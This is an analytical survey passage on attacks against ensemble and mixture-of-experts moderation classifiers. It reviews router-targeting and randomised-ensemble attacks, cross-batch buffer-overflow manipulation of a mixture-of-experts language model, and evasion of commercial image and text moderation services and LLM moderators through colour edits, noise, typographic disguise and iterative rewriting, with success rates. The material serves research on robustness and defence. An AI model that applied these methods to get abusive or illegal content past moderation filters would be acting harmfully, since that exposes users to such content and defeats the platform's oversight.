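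Of the joint attack's 17-point advantage over plain PGD on the whole video model, about 10 points come from adding the router loss and about 7 from general improvements to the whole-model attack. Ten points is a lot for a model that classified only half of the unaltered clips correctly. In a separate comparison, the video mixture was 21.4% accurate under AutoAttack and 6.2% accurate under the joint attack, so an evaluator who relied on AutoAttack would have overestimated the mixture's robustness by 15 points.

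The study by Puigcerver and colleagues differs from both in the effect of a routing change. When a top-1 router over whole networks switches its choice, a different classifier handles the input. In their model, a routing change replaces one small component among many and leaves the rest of the network as it was. Evidence that such a model tolerates routing changes is therefore of little use in judging a filter whose router chooses between separately trained classifiers.

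Pavlitska and colleagues asked a different question, namely whether a mixture resists attacks better than a plain ensemble of the same experts. They trained one network on city streets and another on highways, to label every pixel of a traffic scene. They then combined the two either by a fixed rule (the mean or the maximum of the experts' probabilities) or with one of four learned gates. Their measure is the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 100. For the more robust of two network designs, the results were as follows:

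| Combination | No attack | One gradient step | Ten gradient steps | One pattern for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, mean | 34.2 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Ensemble, maximum | 40.8 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Mixtures, range over four gates | 42.9–44.4 | 7.8–13.0 | 1.2–2.8 | 1.1–3.4 |

The mixtures usually do better under attack, as Pavlitska and colleagues conclude, but they also score higher before it. With the other network design, the maximum ensemble kept 6.1 points against the single pattern, more than any of the mixtures. Ten gradient steps removed at least 93% of every model's performance, so the differences between models under that attack have little practical value. The gates always weighted both experts, so there was no top-k jump to exploit, and none of the attacks targeted the gate. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well these mixtures would withstand a joint attack.

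### When chance picks the expert

A randomised ensemble draws one expert for each submission, with probabilities that don't depend on the content. AEGIS works this way while it is adapting. An attacker has no router to steer, and the chance that a submission succeeds is the probability of drawing an expert it fools.

Suppose a filter randomly picks one of four experts, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and an abusive comment fools only A and B. The comment passes 80% of the time. If the filter makes a fresh draw for each submission, someone who submits the comment twice has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of getting it through at least once. A comment that fools only B passes 30% of the time, but five submissions give it an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of passing at least once.

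An attacker who fools only one of three members gains nothing under a majority vote. If the filter instead picks one member at random with equal weights, the same attacker gets through a third of the time and can keep trying, though some attempts will be flagged. Robust accuracy is normally averaged over single submissions, so it overstates how well a randomised filter protects against someone who can resubmit. The effect is reversed for false flagging, because a person whose harmless post was blocked can also resubmit it.

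### Why an attack on the average loss falls short

Running PGD on a randomised ensemble's expected loss can miss successful attacks completely, as Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. The expected loss is the average of the experts' losses, weighted by their chances of being drawn. It is the obvious surrogate for the ensemble, and researchers used PGD on it to test such defences until 2022.

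They proved the point for linear classifiers. The gradient of the expected loss is a weighted sum of the experts' gradients, so each step of the attack is the same as a step against a single "auxiliary" classifier that lies between the experts and may not be in the ensemble. Suppose the filter draws one of two linear experts with equal probability, their gradients are at right angles, and the attacker may move the input by a distance of at most 1. Each expert's decision boundary is 0.8 away. Moving straight towards one boundary fools that expert, so half of all submissions pass. The gradient of the expected loss points midway between the two directions, and a step of length 1 that way moves the input only 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 towards each boundary. This is less than 0.8, so the attack fools neither expert, and the evaluator would wrongly report that the filter is robust.

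Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, takes the experts one at a time. For linear classifiers it has four steps:

1. Sort the experts by their probability of being drawn, with the likeliest first.
2. For the next expert, compute the shortest route across its decision boundary.
3. Add enough of that direction to the current change to fool this expert, if it is within reach, and rescale the total to the permitted size.
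4. Keep the new change unless it makes the ensemble more accurate on average.

For neural networks, ARC treats each expert as linear near the current input and repeats the procedure in many small steps. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that when the experts are linear and all classify the input correctly, ARC finds a change that fools at least one of them whenever such a change exists.

They tested ARC on a published defence that randomly picks one of two networks. The first network had ordinary adversarial training, and the second trained on images made to fool the first. The table compares the pair with the first network alone.

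| Images and bound | First network alone, PGD | Random pair, PGD on the average loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), 8/255 | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The defence seemed to add 11 to 15 points of robust accuracy, but under ARC the pair was less robust than its first network on every dataset. Simple arithmetic could have cast doubt on the CIFAR-10 result. The pair used the first network about 90% of the time, and PGD on that network alone leaves it 45.7% accurate. Attacking only the first network would therefore leave the pair at most 0.9 · 45.7 + 0.1 · 100 ≈ 51% accurate, ten points below the reported figure.

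Restarting PGD with the wrong surrogate didn't help either. When Dbouk and Shanbhag ran it from ten random starting points and kept the result with the highest average loss, the pair's accuracy was 63.0%, slightly higher than after a single ordinary run.

Training experts to differ makes this error larger. Dbouk and Shanbhag also built a classifier that picks at random among three networks trained with the diversity method Dverge. Each network resisted about 87% of the images made against another, but none of those made against itself. At a bound of 8/255, the classifier was 43.4% accurate under PGD on the average loss and 14.9% accurate under ARC. Because each network was equally likely to be picked, 14.9% accuracy means that an altered image fooled about 2.6 of the three on average, even though images made against one network rarely fooled another.

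### From one fooled expert to as many as possible

ARC guarantees very little about how many experts it will fool. In the example with two linear experts, suppose each boundary is only 0.6 away. The midway step now fools both experts, because it moves 0.71 towards each boundary. ARC first moves the full distance towards the first expert's boundary, then adds the second direction and rescales. It ends up 0.54 towards the first boundary and 0.84 towards the second, so it fools only the second expert and half of all submissions pass.

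Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, in *Lattice Climber Attack*, traced this trade-off by turning two linear classifiers from identical to exactly opposed. PGD on the average loss did better when the classifiers' weaknesses were aligned, and ARC did better when they were not. They describe the attacker's task as a search over groups of experts, where a group is feasible if one input within the permitted bound fools every expert in it. A diagram of the feasible groups, with single experts at the bottom and larger groups above the smaller ones they contain, is close to a mathematical lattice, and the attacker tries to climb as high in it as possible.

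Attacks can then meet one of three standards. Suppose the four experts, A to D, have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the largest groups that one comment can fool are {A, B} and {B, C, D}.

| Standard | What the attack guarantees | Possible result | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | It fools some expert if that is possible | C | 10% |
| Maximal | No further expert can join the fooled group | B, C and D | 50% |
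| Optimal | No feasible group has more total weight | A and B | 80% |

For linear classifiers with two labels, ARC is effective but not maximal, and PGD on the average loss is neither effective nor maximal. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues designed the Lattice Climber to be maximal in that setting. It starts with one expert and tries to add others one at a time, looking for an input that fools the whole enlarged group. They report that it also fools more neural networks at once than earlier attacks.

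They proved that finding an optimal attack is NP-hard, even for linear classifiers with equal weights, so they did not aim for one. No known method solves every case quickly when there are many experts, and twenty experts already form more than a million groups. This does little to protect a small filter, because three experts form only seven groups and an attacker can try them all. With neural networks, even deciding whether one group is feasible is hard, so a failed search never proves that the group is safe.

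### One user's inputs can affect another's

The attacks described so far alter the item the filter is judging. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, changed a language model's answer to a prompt by altering only the other prompts the model was processing at the same time.

Services save money by running requests from several users through a model together, in a batch. In a layer-level mixture, the router sends each token (a word or fragment of a word) to a few experts. To spread the work, some implementations limit how many tokens an expert accepts from one batch:

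limit = k · C · N / n, rounded to a whole number

Here N is the number of tokens in the batch, n the number of experts, k the number of experts per token, and C a setting that gives the experts spare capacity. The usual procedure assigns tokens to experts in batch order. When an expert is full, later tokens skip it or go to another expert, so a prompt at the front of the batch can use up capacity that one at the back would have used.

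Hayes and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept in a toy setting. They used Mixtral, an open language model with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. Mixtral is not vulnerable by default because it doesn't limit how many tokens each expert can process, so they added a limit of 38. The batch held eight prompts of 12 tokens each. The last prompt asked for the sum of 1 and 1, and the attacker controlled the other seven. At first the model gave "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%. The attacker repeatedly replaced random tokens in the seven prompts and kept the replacements that made "2" less likely relative to the most likely wrong answer. After 60 rounds the attacker's tokens had filled one expert, the target prompt had lost its place there, and "1" had become the most likely answer.

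This attacker had considerable advantages. The gap between the two answers was narrow, and the attacker controlled the order of the batch and everything in it except the target prompt, and could see the model's output scores. The attack failed when the limit was half the batch or more, when the target prompt came first, and when the service shuffled the batch. Hayes and colleagues also reused the same seven prompts alongside two other sums, and the model got one of those sums wrong.

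### What carries over to moderation

None of these studies attacked a mixture-of-experts moderation classifier. Their models labelled photographs, video clips and traffic scenes or solved arithmetic problems, so any conclusion about comment filters is an inference from how those filters work.

An attacker might need only a small change to get a comment past MoMoE, the Reddit prototype. In the earlier example, the filter removed a comment because the only expert that voted for removal had a weight of 0.60. Lowering that weight to 0.5 would keep the comment up without changing any expert's vote. With the similarity-based router, a drop of about 0.04 in the comment's similarity to that expert's forum would be enough, if its other similarities stayed the same. But the attacker would have to reword the comment to do this, and making it resemble another forum's posts may also change how the experts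 vote.

The jump that occurs when top-1 routing switches experts should hinder attackers less in text than in images, because the score after a trial edit already reflects any change of expert. Attackers could also search for spellings that make the forum's filter send a comment to the expert least suited to it. The joint attack on video suggests that combining such an edit with one aimed at that expert would work better than either alone. The gain would depend on how often the two edits interfere with each other.

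When AEGIS is not adapting and one expert moderates alone, resubmitting a blocked comment won't get it through, but a comment that fools that expert passes every time.

Cross-batch effects would matter for a guard model that is itself a layer-level mixture whose experts have limited capacity. An abuser could submit harmless posts alongside a violating one, hoping to crowd the violating post's tokens out of the experts that would have detected it. This would work only if the posts landed in the same batch in a favourable order, which an ordinary user can't normally arrange, and if the verdict were close enough to the threshold for a few lost tokens to change it.

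## How often do attacks get past moderation services in use?

In tests on commercial services in 2026, simple edits got between about 1% and more than 40% of previously flagged pornographic images past moderation, depending on the edit and the service. Disguised text got through more than 80% of the time. These attackers knew much less about their targets than those who attacked votes and routers in the laboratory. They had no access to parameters or gradients, and could only submit content and see the service's decision. The other realistic tests used general language models prompted to act as moderators, or classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves.

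### Simple edits to images

In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested three live image moderation services: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They used seven edits of three familiar kinds, blurring, adding noise and changing colours, and sent about 600,000 queries in total. None of the edits requires a substitute model or any knowledge of the service.

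The comparison between the three services used 1,000 pornographic images. An attack counted as successful if the service flagged the original image and allowed the edited one. The success rates therefore leave out the originals that a service missed, which were 88 for OpenAI, 38 for Amazon and 15 for Google. OpenAI's service returns an overall verdict, but the other two return only labels or likelihoods for each kind of content, so the researchers counted an image as flagged if Amazon returned any label, or if Google rated at least one category "likely" or "very likely". Under both rules, one category is enough to block an image, and a customer who used a different rule would get different rates.

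| Edit | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective fixed colour change | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Two other fixed colour changes | 1.8–3.1% | 0.8–1.1% | 1.3–4.2% |
| One kind of noise, similarity of at least 0.6 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

One colour change got 423 images past Amazon's service but only 62 past Google's. Adding noise produced a much smaller gap between the services, so a ranking based on a single edit would be weak evidence of which service is harder to evade.

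The last row depends on a limit on visible change. Alecci and colleagues used a similarity index, on which 1 means identical images, to measure how much of an image's structure survived the edit. For each image, they kept the strongest edit they tried that stayed above the limit. The fixed colour changes had no similarity limit. When they removed the limit, one kind of noise eventually got every flagged image past OpenAI's service, but an image with that much noise may no longer show anything harmful. They did not ask people whether the images at a similarity of 0.6 were still recognisable.

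The researchers also tested OpenAI's service on 11,605 memes and on 3,010 images from the sexual content, violence and self-harm categories of a benchmark of unsafe images. Both sets include harmless images, and the service flagged only 1,337 memes and 704 benchmark images. The three fixed colour changes got 14–21% of the flagged memes and 16–35% of the flagged benchmark images past the service, compared with 1–8% of the pornographic images. Averaged over all the edits, self-harm was the easiest category to get past the filter, followed by sexual content. Violence was the hardest under most similarity limits.

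The rates may be higher because the service had flagged many of these images by a narrow margin, so a small drop in score was enough to get them through. The meme result is also weak evidence about hate speech, although the memes come from a collection built to test its detection. According to OpenAI's documentation, the service checks for hate and harassment only in text. The researchers submitted each meme as an image, so the service presumably flagged most of the 1,337 memes for something else, such as violence.

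### Disguised text

Text services did worse against typographic attacks. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* describes a class of these attacks that place a harmful phrase inside harmless text and use layout and styling to make the phrase stand out. A person sees the phrase at once, but the moderation service processes a sequence of characters in which the visual cues are weak or absent.

The researchers applied the disguise to abusive sentences of at most ten words and tested them on thirteen moderation systems, including several live services. The table shows the share of sentences that four of these services flagged before the attack and after a single attempt. Each range covers five categories of harm.

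| Service | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 78–97% | 0–3% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 78–97% | 0–5% |
| Perspective API | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |

The attackers saw only the services' outputs. They had chosen the style of disguise beforehand, using surveys that measured how easily people could read each one. In the survey of the final candidates, with 250 participants, 92% recognised the harmful content in the style used for the table. The participants knew they were looking for harmful content, so someone scrolling through a forum might notice it less often. But they weren't simply answering "harmful" to everything, since people raised false alarms about 3% of the time in control surveys of harmless text.

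The same researchers also tried three older attacks that misspell or replace words, which got 17–34% of sentences past these four services. That range overstates the attacks' effect because it includes sentences that a service would have allowed unaltered. For example, the older attacks got about 19% of sentences past OpenAI's service, but it also missed 3–22% of the original sentences, depending on the category. Testing only misspellings and synonyms would have made the service look fairly robust.

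Much of the typographic attack's effect comes from diluting the phrase with harmless text. On one service, dilution alone succeeded about 70% of the time, and adding the visual styling raised this to 99%. Because most of the submitted words are added, the attack would exceed the limits on edits that laboratory studies of text usually impose.

### Language models acting as moderators

Some platforms now use large language models as moderators, and researchers can imitate this by giving a general model a policy and asking for a verdict. *EvoHarmBench* does so with 5,002 Chinese texts that had slipped past the filters of real platforms before users reported them. They cover advertising, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography and spam. The benchmark sorts them into 229 groups of similar texts and develops one rewriting strategy for each group, in repeated rounds:

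1. A rewriting model applies the current strategy to every text in the group.
2. The moderator under test allows or blocks each rewrite and gives a reason.
3. A comparison model scores from 0 to 1 how well each rewrite preserves the harmful meaning.
4. A fourth step, again run by a language model, studies the failures and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it scores higher.

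The score of a strategy *s* on a group *X* of texts is

Score(s; X) = (1/|X|) Σₓ bₓ · cₓ

where bₓ is 1 if the moderator allowed the rewrite of text x and 0 otherwise, and cₓ is the comparison model's score. Without the second factor, the loop could succeed by turning abuse into small talk. For the final success rate, a rewrite counts if the moderator allowed it and cₓ is at least 0.5.

Seven leading language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 38.4% of the original texts on average. After twelve rounds of rewriting, the attack success rate was 80.3%, ranging from 73.0% for Gemini to 88.8% for GLM 5.1. Most of the increase came in the early rounds. Among content categories, the success rate was lowest for abuse (62.5%) and highest for pornography (91.7%).

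The starting figure is high partly because the texts selected had all already gotten past a filter. The attacker could also read the moderator's reasons, which is an unusual advantage.

The check on readability is imperfect too. Human annotators read 438 rewrites that moderators had allowed. They found that the harmful meaning survived in 84% of those the comparison model had accepted, but also in 77% of those it had rejected. These judgments don't quite support the benchmark developers' claim that their success rate is a conservative lower bound. If the same proportions hold for the seven leading models, the share of texts that get through with their meaning intact could be anywhere between about 67% and 82%.

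Results also depend heavily on the model that does the rewriting. Gemini missed 37.1% of the original texts. The usual rewriter raised the success rate against Gemini to 73.0%, while a smaller one raised it only to 39.9%. GPT-5.5 lowered it to 12.3%, mostly because it refused to help or produced harmless text.

For each of three source moderators, the developers tested transfer by submitting 1,000 final rewrites unchanged to the other two. The last column of the table gives the target moderator's miss rate on all the original texts.

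| Tuned against | Tested on | Success on the source | Success on the target | Target's misses without rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 50.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 55.4% | 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | 72.3% | 48.7% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 52.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 52.8% | 31.7% |
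| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 52.5% | 36.2% |

The transfer ratio, which is success on the target divided by success on the source, is between 65.7% and 73.2%. This ratio overstates transfer because the target would have missed many of the original texts anyway. Transferred rewrites raised the success rate by roughly 14 to 21 percentage points over the originals, while rewrites tuned directly against these three moderators raised it by 36 to 41.

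Models can also miss harmful text hidden in images. In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,700 images containing harmful text that at least two of three annotators could read. They collected 1,100 online and generated the rest. They told general models that accept images to write down any text in the picture and then judge whether it was safe. GPT-5 judged 98.6% of the images safe, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 84.5% safe.

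The models failed to read the text in most of the images. In others, they read it and still approved the image. When the text was disguised as part of an everyday object, GPT-5 found it in 58 of 100 images, by a lenient measure, but flagged only one. A separate text classifier that receives only GPT-5's transcript could help in such cases, but not when no model can read the text.

### Classifiers under a query limit

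Some tests limit how many attempts the attacker gets for each item. The typographic attack reached evasion rates of up to 100% when the attacker could try up to three styles of disguise per sentence. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, allowed 50 queries per text, because estimates of social media sites' daily posting limits range from 10 to 100 posts per user. They attacked classifiers they had trained to recognise propaganda, check claims, detect rumours and spot extremely partisan news.

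The attack uses a language model to rephrase parts of the text. One version submits whole rephrasings. The other breaks them into small changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in", and combines those that lower the classifier's score most. The table shows the share of texts for which the attack changed the verdict of a BERT-based classifier.

| Task | Average length | Best of three word-replacement attacks | Small changes | Whole rephrasings |
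|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 words | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours | 320 words | 6.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Partisan news | 709 words | 11.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

Attacks on long texts succeeded less often, because 50 queries can test only a few of the possible changes. Whole rephrasings were the most effective but differed more from the original. On propaganda, their average similarity to the original was 0.54 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.71 for small changes. Two linguists who compared a sample of the results usually thought that the new attack preserved meaning better than the best older one, but this doesn't show that either preserved it well.

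Przybyła and colleagues let their attacker see the classifier's score after every query. They did this partly to avoid publishing a tool that would work on platforms, where users normally see only the decision. An attacker who saw only the decision would probably succeed less often within 50 queries. They also counted any change of verdict as a success, so their success rates aren't evasion rates.

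### What partial knowledge was worth in 2020

Before commercial services offered large multimodal models, researchers at Facebook studied what an attacker gains from knowing part of a moderation system. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) attacked six research classifiers that detect hateful memes. Some used an image network trained together with the rest of the classifier, and others relied on a public object detector. The table shows how often changing only the image turned a correct label into a wrong one, whether the meme was hateful or not.

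| What the attacker has | Labels flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole classifier, with its own image network | 98% |
| The classifier's training data | 44% |
| The public object detector that the classifier uses | 45% |
| Only unrelated public image classifiers | 12–17% |
| Nothing, so the attacker adds random noise | 5–8% |

When Evtimov and colleagues attacked a hateful meme classifier, knowing its public object detector helped about as much as having the training data. They made the detector's representation of a hateful meme more like that of a harmless meme with the same caption, without needing to query the classifier. The same approach could work on an ensemble with a downloadable member, although the object detector supplied input to the rest of the classifier and had no vote of its own.

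The classifiers with the object detector also showed gradient masking. One of the detector's internal steps has no useful gradient, so the researchers attacked the whole classifier in two stages. This attack succeeded 24% of the time, less often than the attack that used the detector alone. An attacker who has the whole classifier also has the detector, so the lower figure reflects a weak attack. The researchers call it a lower bound.

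Changing the caption as well as the image made the attack stronger. An attacker with only the training data flipped up to 73% of the most vulnerable classifier's correct labels. These figures probably exaggerate the danger to a good filter. The six classifiers were only 59–63% accurate on unaltered memes, where guessing between two labels would give about 50%. The attacker could also change each pixel value by up to about three times the usual limit of 8/255.

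### What a successful attack reveals about an ensemble

Researchers usually can't learn anything about the individual classifiers in a commercial service from a successful attack. OpenAI says that omni-moderation is built on GPT-4o, but Amazon and Google disclose too little about their image services to tell whether each uses one classifier or several. If an edited picture gets past Amazon's or Google's service, the cause may be a single classifier that failed, a majority of several classifiers that failed, or a first stage that didn't pass the picture on to the next. Separate scores for each category don't show whether a service uses several classifiers, because one network can produce all the scores.

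A platform could use the three image services as an ensemble by buying all of them and blocking anything that at least one flags. Alecci and colleagues tested the services on the same 1,000 images but report success for each one separately, so their results put only loose limits on how many images could get past all three. Under the most effective colour change, the limit is 77 images, because Google's service missed 15 from the start and allowed 62 that it had previously flagged. Under noise at a similarity of 0.6, the limit is 327, and the true number could be as low as zero. If the services failed independently, only 4.4% of the images that all three had originally flagged would get past all of them under this noise.

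The published averages from the transfer test in *EvoHarmBench* also don't show which rewrites got past both moderators. Of the rewrites tuned against GPT-5.5, 76.6% got past GPT-5.5 and 50.3% got past Claude. A filter that blocked whatever either model flagged would let through between 26.9% and 50.3% of them. A filter that blocked only what both models flagged would let through at least 76.6%. Narrowing these ranges requires both models' verdicts on each rewrite.

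### One service is not the whole platform

These experiments tested a single service or model at a time. A platform may combine the service's answer with account checks, user reports and human review. It can also change the item before anyone sees it, for instance by compressing a picture or removing the styling from a comment. A test that submits content directly to a service skips these steps.

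Human review changes the success rate most when an attack leaves a score near the threshold. Suppose 30% of attacked posts get past the automatic filter, but a third of those have uncertain scores and go to reviewers, who catch 90% of them. The share that finally gets through is then

30% · (2/3 + 1/3 · 0.1) = 21%

An attack that drives every score close to zero would keep its full 30% success rate, because no reviewer would see the posts. Two attacks with the same success rate against a service can therefore do different amounts of damage on a platform, and the yes-or-no results in these studies don't show this difference.

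The typographic attack and the images with hidden text work only if people can see the harmful message, so a reviewer who sees the post as it appears on the site will probably recognise it. A reviewer whose software shows only the plain text might miss it. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* measures only automatic detectors, so its results don't show how well reviewers would do.

Przybyła and colleagues argue against running such experiments on real platforms, because attacking a live site could spread more misinformation, would break its terms of service and would be illegal in most countries. The texts behind *EvoHarmBench* are all posts that got past platforms' filters and that users later reported. We can't tell from them how often posters get past the filters, because the collection doesn't count the attempts that the filters blocked.

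## Does hiding the aggregation rule protect the ensemble?

Hiding how an ensemble combines its classifiers' results should help most against an attacker who can't send test queries and has to commit to one input. Even this attacker can get past an unknown rule with an input that fools every classifier, because almost any sensible rule allows what all the classifiers allow. A secret rule can make the attack harder and less certain to succeed, but the available experiments suggest that keeping the classifiers themselves secret protects an ensemble more.

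### An input that fools every member

Let g be the rule that turns the members' votes into a decision, with 1 for "block" and 0 for "allow". Suppose the attacker knows only that the filter allows an item when no member flags it:

g(0, 0, …, 0) = 0

If every member votes 0 on an altered comment, the comment passes under any rule with g(0, 0, …, 0) = 0. Five members can vote in 32 patterns, so 2³¹ rules, or about two billion, meet this condition. The operator could secretly draw a new one of these rules for every submission, and the comment would still pass each time. Similarly, a harmless comment that every member flags is blocked under any rule with g(1, 1, …, 1) = 1.

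The condition holds for majority and weighted votes, block-if-any, random draws and cascades. It also holds for averages, maximums and top-k routing if the members and the combined score share one threshold, since none of these can reach the threshold when every member's score is below it. A union of probabilities, one of the merging rules that TikTok's team tried, is an exception. Three scores of 0.3 combine to 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks a comment that no member would block alone. The attacker can allow for this by getting each of the n scores below t/n, where t is the threshold, because their union is then below t. With three members and a threshold of 0.5, scores under about 0.17 are low enough.

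Without knowing the aggregation rule, an attacker can't safely ignore any member. With margins of 0.4, 1.0 and 3.0, as in the earlier example, beating a majority vote takes a total reduction of just over 1.4, while fooling all three members takes just over 4.4. The attacker also can't tell before submission whether a comment will pass unless all the members agree. Someone who has all the members' parameters can see offline that a comment fools three of five, but can't tell whether three is enough.

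In image experiments, such as the attack by He and colleagues on eleven networks, fooling every member took less extra distortion than this example might suggest. Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, attacked their own defence, XEnsemble, in which several networks check one another's labels. Fooling all of its networks took 29–64% more distortion than fooling the main one, depending on the attack, and up to 2.4 times as long. Even an attacker who knows the rule has to fool at least one network, so 29–64% is a rough ceiling on the distortion a secret rule could add.

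### What knowing the rule is worth

Suppose a filter has five members, and the attacker has a substitute model for each but can't check whether an input that fools the substitute also fools the real member. The attacker can spread the effort evenly, which fools each member with probability 0.6. Or the attacker can concentrate on three members, which fools each of those with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. On average the two plans fool almost the same number of members, 3.0 and 2.9. If the outcomes are independent, the chances of beating a majority vote are:

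- spread: 10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68.3%
- concentrated: 0.9³ + 3 · 0.9² · 0.1 · (1 − 0.9²) + 3 · 0.9 · 0.1² · 0.1² = 77.5%

The table gives the chance of evasion under every rule that counts flags.

| Flags needed to block | Members to fool | Spread | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (block-if-any) | 5 | 7.8% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 33.7% | 14.1% |
| 3 (majority) | 3 | 68.3% | 77.5% |
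| 4 | 2 | 91.3% | 97.7% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% |

An attacker who knows that the filter uses a majority vote will concentrate the attack on three members, which raises the success rate by about 9 percentage points over spreading it across all of them. If the attacker knows that a single flag is enough to block, spreading the attack is better by about 7 points. An attacker who wrongly assumes a majority vote and concentrates on three members when any single flag blocks will have less than a tenth of the success rate that spreading would have given.

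If the attacker thinks majority and block-if-any are equally likely, concentrating succeeds 39.1% of the time and spreading 38.0%. Knowing the rule would raise the average to 42.7%, so secrecy lowers this attacker's success rate by about 3.5 points. The choice of rule has a much larger effect. An operator who openly switches from a majority vote to block-if-any cuts an informed attacker's success rate from 77.5% to 7.8%, but also makes false flagging much easier.

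Suppose the attacker considers all five rules in the table equally likely. An input that fools k members passes under exactly k of the five rules, so the chance of evasion is the expected number of fooled members divided by five. This is 60% for spreading and 58% for concentrating, whether or not the members fail independently. If they do fail independently, an attacker who knew the rule each time would average 63%.

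Transfer between members can remove the attacker's dilemma. If the concentrated attack also fooled each of the other two members half the time, and the spread attack were no more successful than before, concentrating would beat a majority vote 91.8% of the time and block-if-any 18.2% of the time. Concentrating would then be the better plan under both rules, so the attacker would not need to know which one applied.

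A strict rule also leaves an attacker little to guess. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) illustrates this with classifiers that use N yes-or-no features. Evasion is hardest when the attacker must get all N features right, but there is then little uncertainty about what a successful input looks like. If only one feature matters, half of all combinations pass, but an attacker who gets through can't tell which feature made the difference. Likewise, a cautious attacker who knows nothing about an ensemble's rule will try to fool every member. That is also the right plan against a block-if-any rule, so keeping such a rule secret gains nothing against that attacker.

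### Uncertainty as a deterrent

Secrecy can deter an attack that would have worked. *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2008) models evasion as a game in which the attacker gains utility if a message gets through and loses some with every change to it. In the paper's example, the filter uses either a loose or a strict decision boundary, with equal probability, and the attacker gains 5 if the message gets through. A change that loses the attacker 3 gets past only the loose boundary, while one that loses 6 gets past both. An attacker who doesn't know which boundary is in use therefore expects a net loss from either change, even when the filter is using the loose boundary and the first change would have worked.

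An attacker who knows that the loose boundary is in use makes the change that beats only that boundary and comes out 2 ahead. Without that knowledge, the same change has an expected value of 0.5 · 5 − 3 = −0.5, and the change that beats both boundaries is worth 5 − 6 = −1. The attacker does best to leave the message alone, so the filter catches it even when the loose boundary is in use. As in the unanimity argument, an input that defeats every possible rule exists here, but the attacker would lose more by making it than they would gain from getting it through.

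Whether uncertainty about the rule deters the attacker depends on these costs. If the cheaper change cost 2 instead of 3, its expected value would be 0.5, so the attacker would attempt it and succeed half the time. Rewording a comment with a language model costs very little, so uncertainty alone probably won't deter automated abuse. A ban after a failed attempt would increase the attacker's loss from a wrong guess.

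No published experiment appears to vary only the attacker's knowledge of the aggregation rule on a live moderation service. The closest is Biggio and colleagues' experiment on SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter that adds up weighted scores from many small modules and compares the total with a threshold. They used 619 modules and about 75,000 emails. To hide the rule, they computed 100 sets of weights, each from a different random sample of 1,000 emails, and let the filter use one. The attacker knew the threshold, every module's score for any spam email and all 100 sets of weights, but not which set the filter was using.

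This design keeps the modules public and hides only how the filter combines them. But Biggio and colleagues considered it infeasible to devise real modifications to the emails, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a spammer would do by rewriting a message. The unanimity argument also applies to this design, because an email that scores zero on every module passes under all 100 sets of weights as long as the threshold is above zero. Biggio and colleagues also warn that too much randomness can leave the filter with a poor classifier, and they chose samples of 1,000 emails as a compromise between uncertainty and accuracy.

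Standard threat models don't treat knowledge of the aggregation rule separately either. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) defines four levels of attacker knowledge for testing malware, network-intrusion and spam detectors. An attacker at the highest level knows both the model and the defence, but no level covers an attacker who knows the ensemble's members and lacks only the aggregation rule.

### When the members are secret too

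The unanimity argument helps only an attacker who can produce an input that fools every member, which is much harder without knowing what the members are. Wei and Liu measured the difference on CIFAR-10. XEnsemble protected one target network with five others, using ensembles of four networks at a time. The table shows how often the system either labelled an altered image correctly or rejected it, averaged over six versions of an attack.

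| What the attacker knows | Defence success |
|---|---|
| The target network only | 96.2% |
| The target and two of the other five, with a new team drawn for every query | 84.2% |
| The target and two of the other five, with a fixed team | 60.5% |
| Every network, with a new team or a fixed one | 0% |

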